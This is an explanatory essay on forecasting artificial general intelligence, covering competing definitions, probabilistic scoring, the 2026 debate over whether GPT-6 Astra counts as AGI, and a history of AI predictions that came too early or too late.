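# Forecasting AGI: past errors in both directions, and how to act when the date is unknown

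## What does a forecast of AGI claim, and how is it scored?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s and have erred in both directions. Many predicted dates passed with no such machine, while programs managed particular feats years before experts expected them to. The term AGI came later. In the 1990s, a small community outside the mainstream of the field rallied around it, according to *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026). The term has since guided trillions of dollars of investment. Its meaning has also shifted, so two people who argue about when AGI will come may have different events in mind.

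### Four different events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in tournaments of short-range forecasting questions). For this panel, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the standard stays the same if people later get better at their jobs. The panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, rather than when a system will pass a particular test. A footnote to the same results gives a different definition, a commercial system that beats top human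 performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which requires more skill but probably less breadth.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of AGI. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks such as laying bricks and drawing blood. AI Impacts told respondents to exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents were also told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so a machine would count even if nobody had bought it.

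AI Impacts asked other respondents a differently worded question, about full automation of labour. It defined this as the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Feasibility is again enough, so the definition could be met while people still work in every occupation.

The automated coder is much narrower. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because this definition only compares two losses, an automated coder could arrive while human engineers are still worth having. Similarly, a bank would probably rather lose every clerk than every computer, though its computers cannot do everything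 its clerks do. Kokotajlo and colleagues use "AGI" for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Target | Work it covers | Cost condition | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense | Non-physical occupations | At most five times human labour | A majority of the panel |
| HLMI, in AI Impacts' sense | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility; no named judge |
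| Full automation of labour, in AI Impacts' sense | Every occupation, physical ones included | Cheaper than human workers | Feasibility; no named judge |
| Automated coder, in Kokotajlo and colleagues' sense | Software engineering at an AGI company | None stated | What the company would prefer to lose |

A forecaster can therefore give four different dates without contradicting herself. Suppose she expects the automated coder in 2029, because software is text and a computer can check much of it immediately. She expects AGI in the panel's sense in 2036, because law, management and accounting are messier and the system must also be on sale at a tolerable price. She expects full automation of labour in 2050, because robots will take longer, and HLMI in 2053, because people do some tasks that belong to no occupation. A headline could give any of these years as her forecast for "human-level AI".

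Some orderings are harder to defend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey with the same definition of HLMI, calls full automation a "logically similar question". Taken literally, the definitions imply that full automation should come no later than HLMI, because once machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, it's hard to see which occupation is left. Yet the researchers surveyed by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* put full automation about seventy years later than HLMI. A forecaster who expects such a gap needs to explain what an occupation contains besides its tasks.

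A definition of AGI can also be too strict in some ways and too lax in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this complaint about the definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The definition includes robotics, so an AI could do remote jobs or help with research without meeting it. But it doesn't require long-horizon agency (the ability to carry out long projects) or new scientific insight, so an AI could also meet it and be useless for most remote jobs. Forecasters change their own definitions too, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) warns, so a shift in someone's predicted date may reflect a change in what they are predicting.

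### A year needs a probability

"AGI by 2030" is an incomplete forecast because it doesn't include a probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% might say it as a warning, while someone who thinks it is 90% might say it as a plan. A forecaster who has thought about the question has a probability distribution in mind, with some probability for each year and the rest for "much later" and "never". Here is an invented example.

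| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 15% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 32% |
| 2030 | 10% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032–2040, in equal yearly shares | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2100, in equal yearly shares | 15% | 90% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% | – |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028. The median year, by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2031. The median is later because AGI could arrive very late but cannot arrive in the past, so the distribution has a long tail only on the late side. The forecaster gives 2028 only a 15% chance, so reporting it as "her prediction" attributes to her a claim she thinks is probably false.

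The difference between a forecast's median and its most likely year has caused confusion. Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up in which AI improves AI) had moved to 2028 before publication, and that other team members had later medians. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later set out both terms explicitly.

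A forecast can also change just because time passes without AGI. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI and the forecaster in the table has learned nothing else. She removes the 20% she had assigned to 2027 and 2028 and scales the remaining 80% up to 100%. Her new median is 2035, the year the old table reached 60%. Her median has moved four years later in two years, though she hasn't changed her mind about how AI works. A long-tailed forecast will recede like this even when the forecaster is honest, so a receding date doesn't prove that the forecaster is making it up. People often assume it does, and sometimes they are right that the date was made up.

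Surveys have to estimate each respondent's probability distribution from a few answers. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fitted a gamma curve (a smooth curve with a longer tail towards late years) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The survey's headline year is where the average curve crosses 50%, which need not match any respondent's own median.

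Some medians come with a condition attached, and the condition tends to fall off in retelling. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives 2050, but only supposing that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. To find the year by which the outright chance is 50%, one needs the year by which the *conditional* chance is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The panel's conditional 75% year is 2065, so the outright median lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Panel medians do not strictly combine this way, but the correction is roughly that large.)

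### Scoring a probability

The commonest score for such forecasts is the Brier score. With *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. Say a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of next year. If one passes, her score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If none does, it is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, whatever happens.

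The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the score a forecaster should expect from saying *p* works out as

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She can't control the second term. The first is zero only when her forecast is exactly *q*, so exaggerating for effect and hedging towards 50% both worsen her average score.

The score rewards accurate probabilities only on average, over many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten separate events a 10% chance, and one of them happens. Her mean score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. A second forecaster, who declared all ten impossible, scores 0.10, which is slightly worse even though he was "right" nine times out of ten. Now suppose a third forecaster gave the one event that happened a 90% chance. On that event he scores 0.01 and the first forecaster scores 0.81, but nobody can tell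 from a single case whether he knew something or says 90% to everything.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, events to which she gives 10% happen about one time in ten. Across ten independent events with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If none of the events she puts at 10% ever happen, she may be saying 10% when she should say 3%.

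When an event that a forecaster gave a 10% chance happens, it is some evidence against her. Suppose she is either well calibrated or her "10%" events really happen half the time. The surprise is then five times as likely if she is poorly calibrated. Someone who started with odds of nine to one in her favour should lower them to nine to five, so she is still more likely than not to be well calibrated. Three such surprises in a row would move the odds to about fourteen to one against her, but only if they were independent. In AI they often aren't, because one unexpectedly good training method can make a dozen forecasts fail at once, and those failures are closer to one mistake than to twelve.

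A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. Suppose AI systems learn to pass one exam in ten each year. Someone who knows only that rate can give every exam a 10% chance and be well calibrated. Someone who gave 80% to the exam that AI passed and 2% to each of the other nine would have a better mean Brier score, about 0.004 instead of 0.09. A check of calibration alone would miss that difference.

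A timeline can be scored the same way by splitting it into yearly questions. The forecaster in the table gave 42% by the end of 2030, so she will score about 0.18 if there is no AGI by then and about 0.34 if there is. But the yearly questions all depend on a single arrival, which makes them far from independent. Evidence on who forecasts AI well therefore has to come mostly from smaller events.

Older predictions seldom include probabilities, so they have to be scored more crudely. A prediction was *too early* if its date passed without the event, and *too late* if the event happened before its date. Neither label alone shows that the forecaster did badly, because if the date was a median, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect it to pass without the event about half the time. Until AGI arrives, predictions of it can turn out too early but not too late, so any tally of failed AGI dates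 will be one-sided. Predictions that were too late can be found only for feats that machines have already achieved.

### Whether it has already happened

Scoring a forecast of AGI requires agreement on whether AGI has arrived, and in September 2026 people did not agree. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model to date. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang had made the same claim in March, using an interviewer's definition of AGI as an AI able to start and run a company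 worth more than $1 billion. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes him as adding "you didn't say forever", apparently meaning that the company's success need not last.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials made no formal claim to have met this definition. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate workflows of several steps. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored) is only a sample of real work, but this score would have made it hard to support a claim that Astra outperforms humans at "most" of it.

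The strongest evidence on the other side came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for preserving its hidden reasoning between moves. With that system, it also needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, while the benchmark's puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules.

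The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, granted that Astra was impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and denied that success on ARC-AGI was proof of AGI. A few days later, he argued that declaring AGI without first defining it muddies the debate. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he also said Astra fell short of the conventional definitions of AGI.

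Part of this dispute is factual, about how well Astra performs outside tidy tests, and more evidence should narrow it. Much of the rest is about what "AGI" means, which no test score will settle. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, says AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them for. He and Peter Norvig announced its arrival in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, who helped promote the term before the companies adopted it, says a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* first defines AGI, roughly as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and then judges a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to be "almost" there.

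A forecaster's score can depend on who judges whether AGI has arrived. If she said in 2020 that there was a 10% chance of AGI by September 2026, her Brier score would be 0.81 with Brockman as judge and 0.01 with Marcus. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by specifying beforehand that a majority of its panel will decide, but its panelists are then partly predicting the future opinion of panelists.

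## Which predictions of human-level AI came too early?

Turing (1950) proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the machine. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" computers would play this game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, compared with 50% for guessing. He was predicting a machine that would fool people about three times in ten, which is far short of one that can do everything people can.

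In 2000, no program could play the imitation game as well as Turing had predicted. He had specified a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, and ordinary personal computers had much larger hard disks by then. The hardware came on time, but nobody had worked out how to write the program. Turing had labelled the prediction, which he made in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a conjecture, and he may not have meant it mainly as a forecast. In his introduction to the paper, Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy as saying that Turing intended it more as "propaganda" than as a contribution to philosophy.

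### Simon's two predictions

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave much shorter dates. He presented Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) in November 1957, at a banquet for operations researchers (people who use mathematics to help run organisations). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the predictions. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also expected psychologists to put most of their theories in terms of computer programs within those ten years. He added that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but gave no date.

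The chess prediction is the easiest to check. Simon expected a computer to beat the world champion within ten years, but it took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon had warned his audience that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". One could find proofs of mathematical theorems, another could tell the letter O from A, and another played a fair game of checkers. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a man who recalls reading about the chess program behind the forecast and laughing because he "knew too much about chess".

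Simon didn't accept that he had been wrong. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That is defensible if he meant only that computers would one day play better chess than people, which many doubted. But Simon had said ten years, and anyone who planned around that date would have been thirty years too early.

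The chess forecast also rested on a theory about intelligence. Many early researchers thought that whoever found the essence of great chess playing would have found the core of human thought, according to a history of the field cited by Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder. But Deep Blue could beat Kasparov and do very little else, so even a correct date for chess would have been a bad guide to the date of human-level AI.

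In his other famous prediction, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Critics often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that reading, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including some manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services.

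I think this context rescues less of the prediction than it seems to, because comparative advantage is compatible with machines being better at everything.

Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains comparative advantage with a manager who is better than her secretary at both management and secretarial work. If her lead is larger in management, it may still make sense to leave the secretarial work to the secretary. In the same way, people could keep jobs in an economy where machines can do all of them. Simon himself distinguished what machines could do from what jobs people would keep. His sentence about "any work" begins with "technologically", and his passage about people's remaining jobs begins with "economically". The first was therefore a strong claim about what machines could do, and it failed, while the claim about jobs did much better.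 Langlois finds that the 1960 article's predictions hold up "remarkably well", including its emphasis on people's flexible use of their senses, hands and legs.

### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, gave several dates over eleven years, for slightly different events.

| Year of the forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain", which could then design better ones | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, so about 1972 to 1989 |
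| 1962 | A machine at the level of "the baby Newton and better", then an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More likely than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All of these dates have passed, and any of them could be called correct only under a very loose definition of human-level AI. Good (1962) did at least explain some of his reasoning in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated that the machine would cost about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way, because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons and electronic parts would be about a million times as fast. He gave no such reason for choosing 1978, which he introduced with the words "for what it is worth".

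Good also wrote that if he was wrong, people might have to settle for machines with modest intelligence and an immense memory, which would be "fantastically useful for information retrieval". These machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This describes the following sixty years much better than his main forecast does.

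Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his predicted date sixteen years later. The passing of time can explain little of this shift, because even the early end of his 1959 range, about 1972, was still ahead in 1970. He had presumably learned that the problem was harder than he had thought. He remained confident in the general idea, and the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) still suggests an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades".

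### What Minsky wrote, and what *Life* printed

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote, without the hedge, that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and researchers would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this puts the date in the 1990s. Computers of the 1990s could beat Kasparov at chess, but they could not hold a sensible conversation or reliably recognise everyday objects, so the prediction was too early.

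People often attribute a more extreme prediction to Minsky. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level a few months later.

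There are good reasons to leave this quotation out of the record. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI that report that Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared and wrote a rebuttal. Darrach got many other things wrong. He misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", and claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach described seeing it roam the halls although the team had never demonstrated anything for him.

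Minsky's account of what he did believe in 1970 is less well supported than his denial. He later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, that building an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981, after a decade of disappointment had given researchers reason to be cautious. But Minsky wrote the 1967 passage himself, and it shows he was too optimistic even without the *Life* quotation.

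### How common was the optimism?

Simon, Good and Minsky are famous partly because they made bold predictions. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early publications on AI contained no prediction of how soon human-level machines would come. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

The best evidence on what the wider field thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. The computer scientist Donald Michie reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

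So in 1972 only about a quarter of these experts held anything like the views that people now associate with the period. However, 50 years from 1972 is 2022, and few people think that human-level AI had arrived by then. On the usual view, the 32% were also too early, so most of the respondents were wrong in the same direction. The poll is also limited as evidence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie said little about the method, and it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, and by 1972 some of them may already have lost any optimism they had in 1965.

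There were also earlier doubters. In 1961 McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that he underrated computers. Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a longer critique in 1965. Muehlhauser guesses that a careful outsider who studied the question for more than 40 hours at the time would have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky, though he admits that he might have shared the optimism himself if he had spent less than 15. His guess deserves limited weight because he knows how the predictions turned out, but the information needed to doubt the early dates was available at the time.

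### The retreat, and a boom about something else

Funders began to lose patience before most of the early predicted dates had passed. In 1966 an advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. The British government relied on James Lighthill's survey of the field, published in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), when it ended support for AI research in all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time.

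Programs that worked on carefully simplified problems did not work on larger ones. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered a mood of "explosive growth" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory in 1974. When he came back as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that". By 1977 McCarthy was saying that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, which might take anywhere from five to 500 years. That range was too wide to be useful for planning, but it reflected what people knew more fairly than the earlier forecast of 1978.

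Money and excitement returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One system, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

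Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mostly about selling useful, narrow programs, although people often count it as a second round of failed predictions of human-level AI. His evidence is fairly persuasive. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three came from extrapolating computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers were also warning against hype. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, while the boom was still growing, because they feared excessive expectations would end in another collapse.

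The Fifth Generation project is the hardest case for this view, since "intelligent computers" could mean almost anything. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence, but it was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The boom is good evidence that people overestimate the commercial value of new AI products, but much weaker evidence about how they forecast AGI, because few people involved in it were forecasting AGI.

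### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made enough predictions for others to calculate his success rate. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split that description into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge, in random order, whether they had come true. The volunteers could accept statements that had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil had obviously chosen 2009 as a round ten years after 1999.

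| Verdict | Share of 531 assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

On this count, 42% of the assessments were favourable. One volunteer judged all 172 statements and so supplied about a third of the assessments, but the results barely changed when Armstrong and colleagues gave each volunteer equal weight. They consider 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific, such as the prediction that people would be harvesting unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers. A forecaster who sticks to vague or obvious claims can easily do better than 42%, so the figure means little without a judgement of how difficult the predictions were.

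A review that Kurzweil commissioned was far more generous, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. Both reviews concerned the same year, so the gap shows how much the score depends on who does the scoring. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's method of extending exponential trends in computing deserved more trust than his judgement, since he seemed to learn little from his mistakes. Most of his statements for 2009 were about computers and their uses, so his score is only weak evidence of whether he can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

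### Radiologists, agents and code

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts this prediction as missed. It cites the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which found that the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. There is still a shortage of radiologists, and the institute expects the shortage to persist even though it projects that supply will grow by another 25.7% by 2055.

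These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, because the shortage would be worse if medical schools had followed it. They don't show whether the factual part of his prediction was right, that software would read scans better than radiologists by 2021. Even if it did, hospitals could still need more radiologists, either because the job includes other tasks or because cheaper readings lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton inferred the effect on employment directly from capability, though Simon had treated the two separately in 1960.

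The AI Forecast Ledger also records three missed predictions by company leaders, all due in 2025. Elon Musk of xAI predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of the year. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would join the workforce. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code. The Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and judged four missed, but this is a poor estimate of how often such people are wrong, because the site selects the most prominent predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts.

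Some of these verdicts are also debatable. Altman's prediction is quite easy to meet if joining the workforce means doing useful work that a company pays for, but much harder if it means doing a whole job without help. The verdict on Musk's prediction depends on what "smarter" means. He was arguably off by less than a year if Brockman is right about GPT-6 Astra, but if Marcus is right, the event still hasn't happened.

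Amodei's prediction contains a number, so its error is easier to judge. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic was therefore probably still a little below 90% five months after the end of 2025. The company also has unusually good access to AI and a strong interest in using it, and it reported the figure itself. If Amodei meant 90% of all code, Anthropic's figure can't show that his prediction has come close to being true. The share of code that AI writes also differs from the share of engineers' work it does, because people still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

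Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. He estimates that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measured average, and Todd himself argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But it fits the code prediction reasonably well, at least for Anthropic.

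At the far end of Todd's range, things take three times as long as the leaders said. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long. The ratios are similar, but it seems silly to treat the errors as equally bad when one is a year and the other was thirty. A company that hired too few programmers because of a forecast that was a year early could correct the mistake fairly easily, but someone who chose a career in 1957 because computers were about to master chess could not. The ratio becomes important again when the same people make longer forecasts. If what a leader says will take six months tends to take up to 18, what he says will take five years might take fifteen rather than six.

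The trend when the deadline passed also matters. AI's share of Anthropic's code was rising steeply towards the predicted level, so Amodei seems to have been right about the direction and somewhat wrong about the speed. The number of radiologists was rising when Hinton's advice implied that it should fall, and another year or two would not have made him right. For Good's 1978 machine, there was no measure of progress to track, so in 1978 nobody could tell whether he was five years early or fifty.

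## Which feats of AI did experts expect too late?

The doubters of the 1960s made mistakes too. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion was only two years away and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. A ten-year-old beginner had beaten one program. In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost.

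AI researchers enjoyed this a great deal, and some retold it as if Dreyfus had said that computers would never play decent chess. He protested that he had only described the programs of 1965. That is a fair account of his wording, but his argument did imply that progress would be slow. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering nearly two billion sequences. Dreyfus observed that good players notice which part of the board matters and consider only the moves there, and he doubted that anyone could write this skill down as rules.

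Dreyfus was right about how people play chess, and right that the methods of his day would break down on larger problems, as funders discovered a few years later. But he underestimated how far brute-force search could go on faster machines. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov, and it had little of the skill Dreyfus thought essential.

### Go

This approach failed at Go for much longer. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so looking three moves ahead for each side means checking over 100,000 times as many sequences of moves as in chess. It is also harder for a program to tell who is winning, because it can't start by adding up the pieces.

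Soon after Deep Blue's victory, George Johnson wrote about Go for the *New York Times* in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told him it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at the game. The programs of the time made this seem reasonable. Janice Kim, a professional player, had beaten one after giving it a 25-stone head start.

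By 2014 Go programs were much stronger, because they had begun to play out thousands of partly random games from a position and choose the moves that won most often. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, guessed in Alan Levinovitz's *The Mystery of Go* (2014) that beating the top players would take about ten more years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reported that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year, and at that rate would pass the world champion in about a decade.

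Two years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. One of its neural networks, first trained on strong players' games, suggested promising moves, and another estimated who was winning, so the program could concentrate its search on a few lines of play. This is fairly close to the skill Dreyfus had described, except that AlphaGo learned it from examples without anyone having to write it down.

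Hut was wrong by at least 80 years and Coulom by about eight, a modest error given that Coulom had said he was guessing. The trend Bostrom used was real, but it came from programs built with the older method and did not indicate that a better method was about to arrive.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts' surveys are better evidence of expert opinion than famous quotations, because hundreds of researchers answered questions about the same list of feats. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method.

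AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. It drew on two conferences in 2016, when 352 people answered, and in 2022, when about 740 did. In 2023 it expanded to six venues and got 2,778 respondents. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports these figures. It also reports the survey team's warning that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. If these staff expect faster progress than other researchers do, the survey's forecast dates will be later than those of the field as a whole.

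Respondents estimate when a feat will be *feasible*, which means that one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in less than a year if it chose to. Each respondent in 2023 answered for only four of 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. Sandkühler and colleagues combined these estimates using the same curve-fitting and averaging as for the answers on HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement, so the published dates depend partly on the analyst's choices.

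### Eight milestones

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the answers from 2016 and 2022 with what AI had achieved by 2023. The table shows eight of his 32 milestones and adds later results for the two in mathematics.

| Feat | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
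| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain an AI's choice of moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2051 | 2027 | 2025, by a company's own account |
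| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Arguably 2026 |

The 2016 respondents did well on the feats that Alexander could grade. By his count, they predicted six too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. So AI researchers have not always underestimated AI.

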